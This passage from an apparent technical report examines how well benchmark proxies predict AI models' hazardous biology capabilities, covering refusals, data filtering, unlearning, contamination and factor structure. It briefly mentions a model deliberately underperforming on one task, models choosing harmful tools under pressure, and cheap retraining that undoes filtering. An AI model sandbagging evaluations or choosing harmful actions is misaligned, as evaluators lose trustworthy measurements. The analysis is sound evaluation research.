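Very few models therefore have results on both a proxy and a realistic target. Dozens have WMDP scores, and the comparisons of simulated tasks described here cover 13 and 18 models. The evidence on laboratory work comes from Anthropic's 2024 pilot, which had eight participants, and the larger trial, which estimates one effect for the assistance available in mid-2025. These two studies cover too few separate models to estimate a correlation between written scores and laboratory help. Even ten models, each with its own trial of 150 people, would give only a rough estimate.

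### Ability and willingness

A low score on a hazardous task can mean that a model is unable to do it or that it refuses to. The difference matters because users can find ways around refusals, and someone can retrain an open model to remove them.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tests a model's willingness to use a harmful tool, without requiring any hazardous ability. The model has a task to finish and two simulated tools that could each do the job, one safe and one harmful. The harmful tool comes with an explicit warning about its consequences, and the safe one keeps returning errors. The researchers then add pressure, such as a deadline or a shortage of resources. Combining 979 scenarios with six kinds of pressure gives 5,874 tasks.

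General model quality had a correlation of only about 0.10 with safe behaviour, and the researchers describe the two as largely decoupled. The estimate could be imprecise, since with 20 models the confidence interval would run from about −0.36 to 0.52. Still, it is far below the correlations of more than 0.8 between capability and WMDP accuracy. General benchmarks may predict what a model knows about a hazardous subject, but they seem to be poor predictors of whether it would choose a harmful action.

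Ren and colleagues found a similar contrast in 2024. Their capability score correlated at 0.82 with ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises moral considerations, and at −0.50 with safe behaviour on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text games in which a model can act unethically. Both are machine ethics benchmarks, so an expert might well have treated one as a proxy for the other. Resistance to three kinds of jailbreak had weaker negative correlations with capability, from −0.28 to −0.43.

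A model's willingness to do a task can also change with small details. OpenAI's o4-mini chose the harmful tool in 15.8 per cent of cases when the tool's name sounded harmful and 59.3 per cent when it sounded harmless, although the tool's function and the warning stayed the same. Replacing a hazardous task with a safer version changes much more than a name, so an excellent proxy for a model's ability could still be a poor guide to whether the model would cooperate with the real task.

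Refusals affect ability scores too. Beam refused 4.9 per cent of the advanced biology research problems. It scored 37.9 per cent when refusals were counted as wrong and 39.8 per cent when they were excluded, and excluding them moved it from eighth place to sixth. On a separate set of high-risk requests, Beam refused 64.6 per cent, while ten of the 13 models refused no more than 35.9 per cent. Differences that large could give equally capable models different ranks on a hazardous task.

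Refusals could also make a good proxy look bad. Suppose a proxy and a target would correlate at 0.90 if every model answered every question, and that target scores would then average 50, with a standard deviation of 15. If models refused 20 per cent of the target questions on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between models, and refusal rates were unrelated to ability, the measured correlation would fall to about 0.68.

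Refusal rates can also jump between successive versions of a model. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between safe and risky bets. They found that Claude Opus 5.5 was more extreme in its risk aversion than Opus 5 and refused very often. Choosing between bets is very different from performing hazardous tasks, but a similar jump in refusals on a hazardous test could be mistaken for a loss of ability.

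Leaving refused questions out of the score only partly corrects for refusals, because models may refuse the hardest or most dangerous questions and answer the rest. Some multiple-choice tests avoid refusals by reading the probability a model gives to each answer, as Reflection did with WMDP's chemistry questions, but this doesn't work for tasks with many steps. For those tasks, it is usually best to test a version of the model without safeguards and report the released version's refusal rate separately. Evaluators can do this for a closed model only if its developer gives them access to such a version.

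## Training changes that separate a proxy from its target

A developer can raise or lower a model's score on a hazardous task while leaving its score on the proxy almost unchanged. Researchers have done this several times, mostly by removing texts about a dangerous subject from the training data. An evaluator who relied on the usual correlation between the two tasks would misjudge such a model, sometimes by a wide margin.

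### Shared and separate causes

The causes of the two scores can be drawn like this, with each arrow meaning "raises":

general training → general ability → proxy score and target score

practice on questions like the proxy's → proxy score only

hazardous texts, or practice on the hazardous task → target score only

The correlation between a proxy and its target across existing models depends on how the causes of performance happened to vary among those models. Suppose every developer so far has included the same share of virology papers in its training data. Differences in virology knowledge then come almost entirely from general ability, and the proxy and the target could have a correlation close to 1. If a developer leaves the papers out, its next model will do worse on the target but about as well as expected on the proxy. The old correlation can't be used to predict the size of the drop,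 because all the models used to calculate it were trained on the papers.

For models trained in the usual way, target scores fall around a straight line when plotted against general ability. Changing the target-specific cause moves the line's intercept up or down for the altered models. This is differential item functioning, but for a whole task instead of a single question. Some training changes move the proxy's intercept instead.

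| Training change | Shift at equal general ability | Danger, judged from the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering or unlearning | Target score falls | Overstated |
| Specialised training, or new tools | Target score rises | Understated |
| Test questions in the training data | Proxy score rises | Overstated |

The correlation between a proxy and its target can stay high even when some models' target scores shift a lot. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.875 between general capability and accuracy on WMDP's biology questions. If half of their models had scored one standard deviation lower on those questions, regardless of ability, the correlation would still have been about 0.78, which most evaluators would accept in a proxy. However, a line fitted to all the models would overestimate the altered models' accuracy by half a standard deviation on average and underestimate the others' by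 the same amount.

### Removing hazardous knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, with and without texts on hazardous biology. Their filter used a list of 6,178 technical terms that another language model had extracted from papers on the subject. The strong version removed every document containing at least two of these terms, about 8 per cent of the main training data. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the last phase of training and restored some.

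*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) instead removes knowledge from finished models, a process called unlearning. Its method, CUT, finds a direction in a model's internal activity by taking the difference between the activity when a prompt describes the model as a novice in a subject and when a prompt describes it as an expert. CUT then retrains a few layers so that hazardous texts push the activity along this direction towards "novice", while activity on Wikipedia text stays the same.

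In both experiments, WMDP's biology questions can play the part of the target, and MMLU can play the part of the proxy.

| Model | Treatment | WMDP biology (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9-billion-parameter model | None | 43.0 | 44.9 |
| 6.9-billion-parameter model | Strong filter | 35.4 | 43.2 |
| 6.9-billion-parameter model | Milder filter | 34.0 | 44.8 |
| Zephyr-7B | None | 65.5 | 58.5 |
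| Zephyr-7B | Unlearning | 29.3 | 57.0 |
| Yi-34B | None | 76.3 | 72.9 |
| Yi-34B | Unlearning | 30.9 | 69.0 |

Guessing gives 25 per cent on both tests. The first three WMDP scores come from a subset of questions that are harder to answer by elimination, so they aren't comparable with the others.

The milder filter halved the model's margin above chance on WMDP and lowered its MMLU score by 0.1 points. Unlearning had a larger effect. After unlearning, Yi-34B scored 31 per cent on WMDP, whereas a line through the scores of the untreated Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B predicts about 73 per cent, given its MMLU score after unlearning.

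The size of the shift also depends on how the question is asked. When O'Brien and colleagues scored each answer separately, so that the model couldn't compare the options, the strong filter lowered accuracy from 36 to 24 per cent, which is no better than chance.

Proxies closer to the target tracked it much better than MMLU as a whole did. Li and colleagues also tested the models on 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Both models scored about as well on these as on WMDP, both before and after unlearning. Unlearning sharply lowered Zephyr-7B's scores on introductory virology but not on college biology. After unlearning, virology would therefore have been a fairly good proxy for the withheld questions, and college biology a poor one.

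This partly justifies choosing a proxy by its subject. Among ordinary models, a test on another subject may predict the target just as well. But once a developer removes knowledge of one subject, only a test that draws on that knowledge will detect the change. The evidence is thin, since it comes from two models. The withheld questions were also multiple-choice items from the same project as WMDP, so the result doesn't show that the models would have given less practical help in a laboratory.

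### Gaps that grow with model size

The gap between filtered and unfiltered models seems to grow with model size, so an evaluator probably can't measure the shift once and subtract the same amount for every model.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a hazardous subject. They removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, slightly lower in biology, and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects. These models predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computing power. An evaluator who inferred their medical knowledge from their general ability would overestimate it by that factor.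 When whole documents were removed instead, the factor was only about 30.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trend in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The gap widened with model size on the removed subjects and stayed small on the others. The paper's own method confines subjects such as virology or cybersecurity to separate modules of the network, which a developer can switch off. One training run can then produce a restricted version for the public and a full version for trusted users, and the two would score almost the same on a general benchmark.

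The clearest measurement of a changed slope comes from protein language models, which learn to fill in missing amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained such models with and without viral proteins, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. In one test, the models predicted how mutations affect a protein, and were scored by the Spearman correlation between their predictions and laboratory results. This table shows how much the score rose from the smallest model to the largest.

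| Training data | Gain on viral proteins | Gain on other proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.196 | 0.232 |
| Filtered | 0.071 | 0.231 |

For each 0.10 gained on other proteins, the unfiltered models gained about 0.08 on viral ones and the filtered models about 0.03. Filtering therefore changed the slope as well as the intercept. A correction estimated from small models would be too small for large ones.

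The share of the viral gain that survived filtering is uncertain. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, and their 95 per cent interval runs from 13 to 60 per cent. The drop also varied widely across viruses. In the largest model, it averaged 0.34 for retroviruses but 0.02 for the family that includes influenza. An average over all viruses could therefore be a poor proxy for performance on any one of them.

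### Raising the target score

Overstating a model's danger wastes time on unnecessary tests, but understating it is worse because it can lead an evaluator to approve a dangerous model.

Maiwald and colleagues, for example, retrained their filtered models on the viral proteins they had left out. In models with 650 million parameters, this closed gaps of 0.36 to 0.44 nats on viral proteins (a nat is a unit of prediction error), while performance on other proteins got worse by 0.01 to 0.03 nats. Someone who measured only the other proteins would have concluded that the models had become slightly weaker. Retraining cost less than $80, even for the largest model.

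The experiment restored an ability that filtering had removed, so it doesn't show how far specialised training could push a model beyond the ordinary level. Maiwald and colleagues also stress that their tests measure skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm, and that no benchmark yet links the two for models of this kind.

Specialist models pose another problem because many of them can't be tested on general benchmarks. A protein model works with amino acid sequences and can't answer MMLU questions, so its row in the score matrix would be empty, or at chance level if it were forced to answer. An evaluator who treated low general ability as a sign of safety would clear the model, even though some researchers worry that models like this could help design new pathogens.

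Language models have been harder to retrain. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on 305 million tokens of hazardous-biology text over 10,000 steps. The models resisted relearning the material for far longer than models with safeguards added after training, which usually fail within a few hundred steps. Li and colleagues acknowledge that unlearning doesn't stop someone from teaching an open model the material again. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, a later version of the unlearning method failed after one-thirteenth as much retraining text as their strictest filter. But even for the filtered models, Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of O'Brien's retraining runs would cost only about $50 if suitable text is available. A target score measured when an open model is released may therefore not describe the versions in use a few months later.

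Tools can raise the target score without any training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about hazardous biology and gave them to their models with and without a passage containing the answer. The filtered models did well when they had the passage. A model with a search tool could find such passages itself, so a proxy run without tools would understate what it can do. The team adds that a person could also find such accessible information without the model, which limits how much extra help the model provides.

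Reinforcement learning in a hazardous field could also move a language model's target score. In the earlier example, a predicted target score of 45 left a 10 per cent chance that the model was over the danger line of 60. Suppose the developer had also trained the model to plan virology experiments, and this added 14 points to the target score without affecting the proxy. The expected score would rise to 59, and the chance of being over the line to about 47 per cent. If filtering had instead removed 14 points, the chance would be below 1 per cent. The 14 points are invented, but underestimating the target score clearly does more harm than overestimating it by the same amount.

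### Raising only the proxy score

A proxy score can rise without any change in the target because the test questions were in the training data (contamination) or because the developer trained the model on similar questions. Some of the improvement from training on similar questions may be real skill, but some may help only with that style of question.

WMDP is quite vulnerable to this. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46 per cent of the biology questions right. They also showed three language models the answer options without the questions, and the models picked the right answer 50 to 55 per cent of the time. At least one of them, Llama 3.3, is unlikely to have memorised the answers, because its training data reportedly ended before WMDP came out. All three models got the same 405 questions right this way, nearly a third of the total. The team's own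 unfiltered model scored 73 per cent on those questions and 43 per cent on the rest.

The same team had a language model rewrite papers on hazardous biology so that the content was wrong, then trained their filtered models on the results to try to make them more ignorant. The models' WMDP scores often went up instead. The team suspects that the texts made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better. The rewriting may also have left some correct facts in place.

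An inflated proxy score makes a model look more dangerous than it is, but contamination in the models used to fit the line can make a new model look less dangerous than it is. Suppose the older models' proxy scores were all inflated by 10 points, and the line has a slope of 0.8. A new model without contamination would score 10 points lower on the proxy than an equally able older one, so its predicted target score would be 8 points too low.

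A model that deliberately did badly on only one of the two tasks would separate the scores in the same way.

### Detecting a shift

The standard test compares a group of models with ordinary training to a group with altered training. An evaluator fits a line predicting target scores from general ability in the first group, then checks whether the second group lies above or below it. If the lines for the two groups have different slopes, the shift depends on ability, as it did for the protein models. With a typical error of 12 points, the evaluator would need about a dozen independent models in each group for a good chance of detecting a 14-point shift.

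Comparing two versions of the same model takes far fewer models, because the versions share an architecture and most of their training data, which removes most of the scatter found between unrelated models. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered and mildly filtered models differ by 0.1 points on MMLU and 9 points on WMDP, so WMDP shifts by about 9 points relative to MMLU.

Both tests need target scores from altered models, so the shift can't be measured directly for a target that nobody will run. A model trained with the hazardous texts and one trained without them can have identical proxy scores, and then no analysis of those scores will show which is which. Adding other general benchmarks won't help, because filtering barely affects them.

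The evaluator can still look for a shift on a safe test that draws on the same knowledge as the target. If a model's WMDP score is far from the level expected for its general ability, its developer has probably changed something relevant. This check would have caught the unlearned models easily and the filtered ones less easily. It wouldn't detect a change in a skill that WMDP doesn't measure, such as guiding someone through a laboratory procedure. Contamination could also hide the effect of filtering by raising the WMDP score back to the expected level.

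### How far similar training helps

One reply is that these models are unusual. Most frontier developers train on much the same web text with much the same methods, so the intercept should be about the same for all their models, and past correlations should hold for the next release. The formulas of Ruan and colleagues still worked well on newer models, which is some evidence for this. The reply is a good one for general-purpose models with ordinary training.

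The link between a proxy and its target is getting weaker because developers have begun to filter training data. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that frontier developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, increasingly filter data before training. O'Brien and colleagues found that nothing such developers had published by mid-2025 gave a precise account of what they removed, how much, or how well it worked. An outside evaluator therefore can't sort current models into filtered and unfiltered groups.

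Developers seem unlikely to all filter in the same way for now. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists high costs, filtering errors and damage to data quality as obstacles, and developers will probably deal with these differently. If they did all filter in the same way, the proxy and the target would have a new stable relationship, and the evaluator would only need new target data to find it. The experiments used models far smaller than those at the frontier. If the gap keeps growing with model size, filtering could matter more for frontier models than it did in any of the experiments, though the trend may not continue.

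The reply also barely addresses models that people alter after release. Two copies of an open model have the same training history until someone retrains one of them on hazardous material, and general benchmarks may show almost no difference between them afterwards. The reply does not cover specialist models or familiar models given a new search tool.

A developer is in a much better position than an outsider because it knows what it removed and can run the closest safe tests on versions with and without the hazardous material. Training a second large model would be very expensive, but a modular design like the one Roland and colleagues propose produces both versions in a single training run.

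## How factor structures change with the models sampled

A proxy that tracked its target well across last year's models may track it less well across this year's, even if no developer has added or removed hazardous material. Most recent analyses need only one or two factors to describe benchmark scores, but the loadings of individual tasks seem less stable than the number of factors. An evaluator relies on the loadings of the proxy and its target, so a stable number of factors offers limited reassurance.

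### Levels of measurement invariance

Measurement invariance means that a test relates to its latent factor in the same way in every group of models. *Position* uses the psychometrician William Meredith's formal definition, which requires that the distribution of scores at each level of the factor not depend on the group. In the linear factor model, a score is an intercept, plus the loading times the model's level on the factor, plus a remainder. The loadings here are in points per unit of the factor, because rescaling each group's scores separately would hide differences between groups. Researchers test invariance in stages, each requiring more of these terms to match across groups.

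| Level | What must match between groups | What an evaluator can then do |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which tasks depend on which factor | Treat the proxy as relevant to the target in both groups |
| Metric | The loadings as well | Convert a gain on the proxy into an expected gain on the target |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Compare models from different groups, or use one danger threshold for all of them |
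| Strict | The task-specific variances as well | Use the older group's scatter for the new group |

Suppose that ordinary models score an average of 40 + 10f on the target, where f is their position on the factor. If reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, average 40 + 15f, metric invariance fails because the same gain in ability adds more points to their scores. If they average 55 + 10f, the loadings match but scalar invariance fails, and an evaluator using the equation for ordinary models would underestimate reasoning models' scores by 15 points on average. Filtering hazardous texts out of the training data lowers the intercept.

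According to *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), direct comparisons between groups can't be interpreted until researchers have established scalar invariance, or its equivalent for answers on a rating scale. That is the right standard for a threshold applied to both old and new models. If an evaluator only wants to rank models within one group, it is enough for both tasks to load strongly on the factor in that group.

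Even with complete invariance, a fitted line can give poor predictions for a new generation of models. Suppose that proxy scores are 50 + 10f and target scores are 40 + 10f in every group, each with scatter that has a standard deviation of 5 points. If the older models have an average f of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a regression of target on proxy has a slope of only 0.8, because some of the variation in proxy scores is scatter. A new generation with an average f of 2 would average 70 on the proxy and 60 on the target, but the line predicts 56. Underestimating the stronger generation is the dangerous kind of error. The ratio of the two loadings, which is 1 here, correctly converts the generation's average gain on the proxy into its average gain on the target.

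### Two practical checks

Formal tests of invariance need many models in each group. A quicker check is Tucker's congruence coefficient, which compares a factor's loadings in two samples:

φ = Σaᵢbᵢ / √(Σaᵢ² × Σbᵢ²)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the loadings of task i in the two samples. The coefficient is 1 if the two sets of loadings are proportional, and researchers often treat values of 0.95 or higher as equivalence. The coefficient ignores intercepts, so it can't establish scalar invariance.

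A second check is to leave out one model family at a time, extract the factors again and see whether they change. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, used both checks on a questionnaire about habits such as hedging and refusing. Twenty-five models from 17 developers each answered it 30 times, and their answers yielded five factors. The factors from the first 15 rounds matched those from the last 15, with congruences of at least 0.957. But both halves came from the same 25 models, so the match is little evidence that other models would produce the same factors.

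Contreras ran a harder test by removing each developer's models in turn. At least 90 per cent of the questions stayed on their original factor each time. The verbosity factor had looked stable across the two halves, but its congruence fell to 0.611 without OpenAI's four models. Stable factors can also fail to measure what their names suggest. The models' self-descriptions had an average correlation of only 0.09 with human ratings of their behaviour.

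Congruence is a weak check on a general factor, because two sets of large, positive loadings will look similar almost regardless of their details. For example, if 11 tasks have equal loadings in one sample, and one task's loading drops to zero in another sample while the rest stay equal, the congruence is still 0.953. If that task were the evaluator's proxy, the congruence would not reveal the problem, so it is better to check the task's loading directly.

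### A shrinking first component

Krakauer collected scores for 39 models, released between February 2019 and December 2025, on 14 benchmarks. Only 42 per cent of the pairs of model and benchmark had a score. He divided the models into four periods and ran a principal component analysis on each, using MMLU, HumanEval and two mathematics benchmarks. The last column below corrects an apparent scaling error.

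| Period | Models | First component's share | Second eigenvalue, as published | Second eigenvalue, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% | 1.24 | 0.83 |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% | 1.88 | 1.41 |

The first component's share of the variance fell from 92 to 64 per cent once reasoning models arrived. Krakauer takes this as a sign of an emerging second dimension that separates models that search deeply for an answer from those that recall a wide range of facts.

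The published second eigenvalues appear to be too large by a factor of n/(n − 1), where n is the number of models, probably because the standardisation step divides by n and the correlation step by n − 1. The paper's appendix gives 0.24 and 0.42 for the two middle periods, which fits this explanation. The first period can also be checked, because three models can produce only two components and the eigenvalues of four benchmarks must add up to 4. If the first component accounts for 79 per cent of that total, the second eigenvalue must be about 0.84.

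The correction matters because Krakauer applies the Kaiser rule, which keeps factors with eigenvalues above 1. The published values give a second factor in both the first and last periods, but the corrected values give one only in the last. Even that factor means little, because four models can produce only three components. Their eigenvalues average 1.33, so a second eigenvalue above 1 would be common even with random scores.

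Krakauer's appendix uses a better test, parallel analysis, which finds exactly one factor in each of the two middle periods. Krakauer acknowledges that the last period has too few models for this test. The first eigenvalue in that period is about 2.56, which only matches the threshold for seven models, and the threshold is higher for four. Unrelated scores from four models would give the first component roughly 60 per cent of the variance, so the observed 64 per cent is close to what chance alone would produce.

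The four models therefore provide almost no evidence about reasoning models in either direction. The average correlation among them was 0.43, and a single correlation of that size from four models has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.91 to 0.98. Krakauer describes the second factor as suggestive and his conclusions as provisional, which is fair, though the title *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* implies much more certainty.

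He also argues that specialisation is growing beneath the general factor. After he removed the first component from five benchmarks, the remaining correlations were mostly negative, with an average of −0.24, and he reads this as models giving up one ability to gain another. But removing the component would produce a similar average even without such trade-offs. When all the benchmarks have nearly equal weights on the first component, as these did, each model's leftover scores add up to almost zero. A positive leftover score on one benchmark must then be offset by negative scores on others, and the expected average correlation is −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25.

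The leftover correlations may still be informative. The one between competition mathematics and graduate-level science fell from 0.92 in the second period to 0.13 in the third. Krakauer suggests that developers had begun to specialise. The drop would matter to an evaluator using one of these tests as a proxy for the other, but each figure comes from only seven models.

### Two factors in a newer score matrix

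The BenchPress score matrix from May 2026 covers far more reasoning models. Of the 84 models, Zeng and Papailiopoulos label 51 as reasoning models and 31 as non-reasoning. If reasoning models had broken up the general factor, it should be weak here, but it isn't. In the largest complete blocks of the table, the first two components explain over 90 per cent of the variance:

| Benchmarks | Models | First component | First two components |
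|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42 | 90.4% | 97.6% |
| 7 | 11 | 78.2% | 91.2% |
| 10 | 7 | 86.5% | 95.0% |
| 13 | 6 | 89.6% | 95.9% |

The first row is the most convincing, because a row with only six or seven models can't produce many components in any case. These shares aren't directly comparable with Krakauer's, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos centred each benchmark's scores but didn't rescale them to the same spread, so benchmarks with widely spread scores count for more.

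They also checked whether two factors remained the best choice for newer models. They learned the factors from older models, then used the known scores of a held-out group of newer models to predict their remaining scores. Two factors again gave the lowest error on the logit scale. This is good evidence that newer models don't need a much more complicated description, at least for predicting scores on public benchmarks.

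It is weaker evidence that only two factors exist, because a real third factor could make predictions worse if the data were too sparse to estimate it well. Each extra factor adds values to estimate, and more than three quarters of the table is empty.

### Wide and narrow samples

Both results can hold because the first component's share depends on how widely the models are spread in ability, and it can change even when measurement invariance holds perfectly. If k tasks all correlate with one another at r, the first component's share of the variance is:

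share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

In a hypothetical example, scores on each of four tasks rise by 10 points per unit of general ability, with independent scatter that has a standard deviation of 5 points. If ability has a standard deviation of 1 across the models sampled, the tasks correlate at 0.80 and the first component explains 85 per cent of the variance. In a group of more similar models, where ability has a standard deviation of 0.4, the same tasks correlate at 0.39 and the first component explains 54 per cent. This drop is another case of range restriction.

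Zeng and Papailiopoulos's models range from a one-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-5.5, so a strong first component is expected. Krakauer's later periods cover a much narrower range of models. When he pooled all the models with complete scores on his four benchmarks, adding them in order of release, the first component always explained more than 90 per cent of the variance, and it explained 93.3 per cent once every model was included.

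Krakauer's best evidence for a decline is a comparison of the two middle periods on five benchmarks, using seven models from each period. The first component's share fell from 92 to 77 per cent. He rules out general improvement over time as an explanation because each period is short. But the earlier period lasted about a year, and its models ranged from 0 (Llama 2 70B Chat) to at least 58 (GPT-4) on his scale of general ability. The later period lasted six months. If the spread of ability in the later period was a little over half that in the earlier one, the formula would give the same fall without any change in how the benchmarks work.

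He also removed the release-date trend from the scores of 19 models, which lowered the first component's share from 90 to 77 per cent. He takes the match with the later period's figure as a sign that 77 per cent is the factor's current strength. But removing the trend also narrows the range of ability, and a narrower range could explain why both figures are low. To tell a real change from a narrower range, an analyst would have to compare the loadings, in points per unit of ability, and the scatter around them, rather than shares of variance.

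Whichever explanation is right, a proxy will separate this year's frontier models less well than the pooled results suggest. The cause matters more for predicting the next generation of models, because the old loadings should still apply if only the range has narrowed.

### The same number of factors, different loadings

Even when two samples of models each have one dominant factor, a task can depend on it strongly in one sample and weakly in the other. HumanEval may be an example. In Krakauer's analysis of 19 models on five benchmarks, HumanEval's weight on the first component was 0.45, similar to the other four benchmarks' weights. In a second analysis, which added MMLU-Pro and had complete scores for only nine models, its weight was 0.20. These weights convert to loadings of about 0.95 and 0.39, so the first component explained 91 per cent of the variance in HumanEval scores in the first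 analysis and 15 per cent in the second.

Parallel analysis kept one factor both times, and the congruence across the five shared benchmarks is about 0.97, which passes the usual standard. An evaluator who was using HumanEval to judge general ability would have seen no warning in either check.

Krakauer's explanation is that models now use tools such as code interpreters for procedural work. That seems doubtful, since he also says these benchmarks were designed to test models without tools. HumanEval may have become too easy for its scores to distinguish recent models, or the nine models may be unrepresentative. With only nine models, the loading estimated at 0.39 could be as high as about 0.84.

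His main evidence for a change in the factor itself is what he calls "the great rotation". When he added models in order of release, adding DeepSeek V3 rotated the first component on the five benchmarks by 6.4 degrees. Congruence is the cosine of this angle, so the old and new components had a congruence of 0.994. The rotation would have to reach about 18 degrees for congruence to fall below 0.95. Removing DeepSeek V3 from the full sample moved the component by 5.6 degrees, so one unusual model accounts for most of the effect.

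The meaning of the smaller components also depends on the models and benchmarks sampled, and Ruan and colleagues warn that their analysis depends heavily on both choices. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) repeated that analysis with 32 benchmarks. Five components still explained about 97 per cent of the variance, but they didn't match clear topics as they had for Ruan and colleagues. One component roughly combined mathematics and coding. An evaluator who had picked a proxy because it loaded on a programming component, for example, might not find that component in the 32-benchmark analysis.

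### The base model as a common cause

Many open models are fine-tunes of the same few base models, and a shared base can make unrelated tasks correlate. Suppose the fine-tunes of one base average 40 on both a proxy task and a target task, and an equal number of fine-tunes of another base average 60 on both. Within each base, scores on the two tasks are unrelated, and each task's scores have a standard deviation of 5 points. The correlation across all the models is 0.80, but the proxy would not help an evaluator predict which of two fine-tunes of the same base scores higher on the target.

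Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, tried to separate the effect of the base model from the relationships between capabilities. They used the scores of over 1,500 models on six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard. They assume that a few capabilities determine the scores in the same way for every base model. Among fine-tunes of one base model, each capability can also affect those that come after it in a fixed order, with a strength that can vary between base models.

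For each base k, the team used independent component analysis, which finds weighted sums of the benchmark scores that vary independently of one another. Under their assumptions, the table of weights, Mₖ, splits into two parts:

Mₖ = BₖH

H converts benchmark scores into capabilities and is the same for every base. Bₖ contains the links between capabilities for base k and has zeros above its diagonal because later capabilities can't affect earlier ones. The independent components are found in no particular order, so the program tries every order and keeps the one that lets a single H best fit all the bases.

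The team applied this method to models fine-tuned from four base models, two from the Llama family and two from Qwen. They found three capabilities, which they interpret as general reasoning, instruction following and advanced mathematics, with earlier ones affecting later ones. To test this, they trained three models on about 500 instruction-following examples, and scores on hard mathematics problems also rose. This supports the link from instruction following to mathematics scores, but the researchers note that some of the gain may come from better instruction following rather than better mathematical reasoning.

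The link between two capabilities can also be stronger among fine-tunes of one base model than among fine-tunes of another. A test of instruction following could then be a good proxy for mathematical ability in one group and a poor one in the other, even if the instruction-following and mathematics tests measure their capabilities equally well in both. Measurement invariance doesn't determine how strongly the capabilities correlate, so an evaluator would need the correlation among fine-tunes of the relevant base.

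Jin and colleagues assumed that H was the same across base models, so their results can't confirm it. When they repeated the analysis with two smaller base models added, instruction following and mathematics kept their meaning, but the first capability changed from general reasoning to a trade-off between reasoning and instruction following. This happened even though the added models had principal components similar to those of the original four, which is a reason to doubt that the first capability would mean the same thing for a very different base model.

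### Comparing model families directly

The closest thing to a direct test of invariance between model families compares their answers to individual questions. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, analysed the answers of 1,000 open models to 14,042 MMLU questions. They sorted the models into ten bands of ability, compared how often two families answered each question correctly within each band, and pooled the results across bands. This is the Mantel-Haenszel method, a standard test for differential item functioning.

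In comparisons with Llama models of similar ability, 43 per cent of the questions were flagged for Mixtral models, 45 per cent for Solar and 30 per cent for Yi. By the usual standard, a question is flagged if the odds of a correct answer differ by a factor of at least about 1.5 between equally able groups, for example if one group answers correctly 50 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent. Questions in science, technology and mathematics were flagged 7 to 8 percentage points more often.

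Many individual questions therefore seem to lack scalar invariance between families. The effect on the overall MMLU score should be smaller, because the method matches models on an ability estimated from the same test, so questions that favour one family roughly balance those that favour the other. A short proxy on a single subject might lack that balance and make one family look better or worse than it is.

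The number of flagged questions warrants some caution because the models are so closely related. The 1,000 rows cover only about 50 combinations of base family and size. If most of the models in a family descend from one or two bases, a flagged question may reflect something those bases happened to learn that the next model in the family might not share.

Paquin and Jain also estimated question difficulty separately for 99 early models, such as Pythia and Llama 2, and 606 later ones, such as Llama 3 and Qwen2. The two sets of difficulties correlated at 0.83, whereas noise alone would have lowered the correlation only to about 0.97. The order of difficulty mostly carried over, but it changed enough that a small set of questions chosen to suit early models could be a poor test of later ones. None of these models is a current frontier model.

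Their data also hint at how models trained for reasoning might differ. Across 1,000 models, ability on science and mathematics questions correlated at 0.965 with ability on the rest, and the gap between the two had a standard deviation of only 0.19. For Qwen2-72B, which they class as tuned for reasoning, the gap was 0.88, more than four standard deviations from the average. A new model under test could be a similar exception, despite the nearly perfect correlation.

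Nobody seems to have published a full invariance test between reasoning and non-reasoning models, or between developers, on capability benchmarks. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) suggested testing invariance between Llama and GPT models on personality questionnaires, but couldn't do so because the factor models didn't fit the language models' answers well enough.

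A proper test on capability benchmarks would go roughly like this:

1. Choose several benchmarks for each factor, all hard enough that neither group is close to the maximum score.
2. Run distinct reasoning and non-reasoning models under the same conditions, with enough overlap in ability to compare them.
3. Fit the same factor structure in both groups, leaving the loadings and intercepts free to differ.
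4. Force the loadings to be equal, then the intercepts, and then the task-specific variances, and check how much worse the fit becomes at each step. A common rule treats a fall in CFI of more than 0.01 as a failure.
5. If a step fails, find out which benchmarks caused it.

The main obstacle is the small number of models. Even if every model in the BenchPress matrix had complete scores, a loading of 0.80 would have an interval of about 0.67 to 0.88 among the 51 reasoning models and 0.62 to 0.90 among the 31 others. A comparison of the two groups could detect a large change in a loading but easily miss a drop from 0.80 to 0.70. Kearns adds that the standard statistics for factor models may not apply to language models as they do to people, partly because developers choose which results to report.

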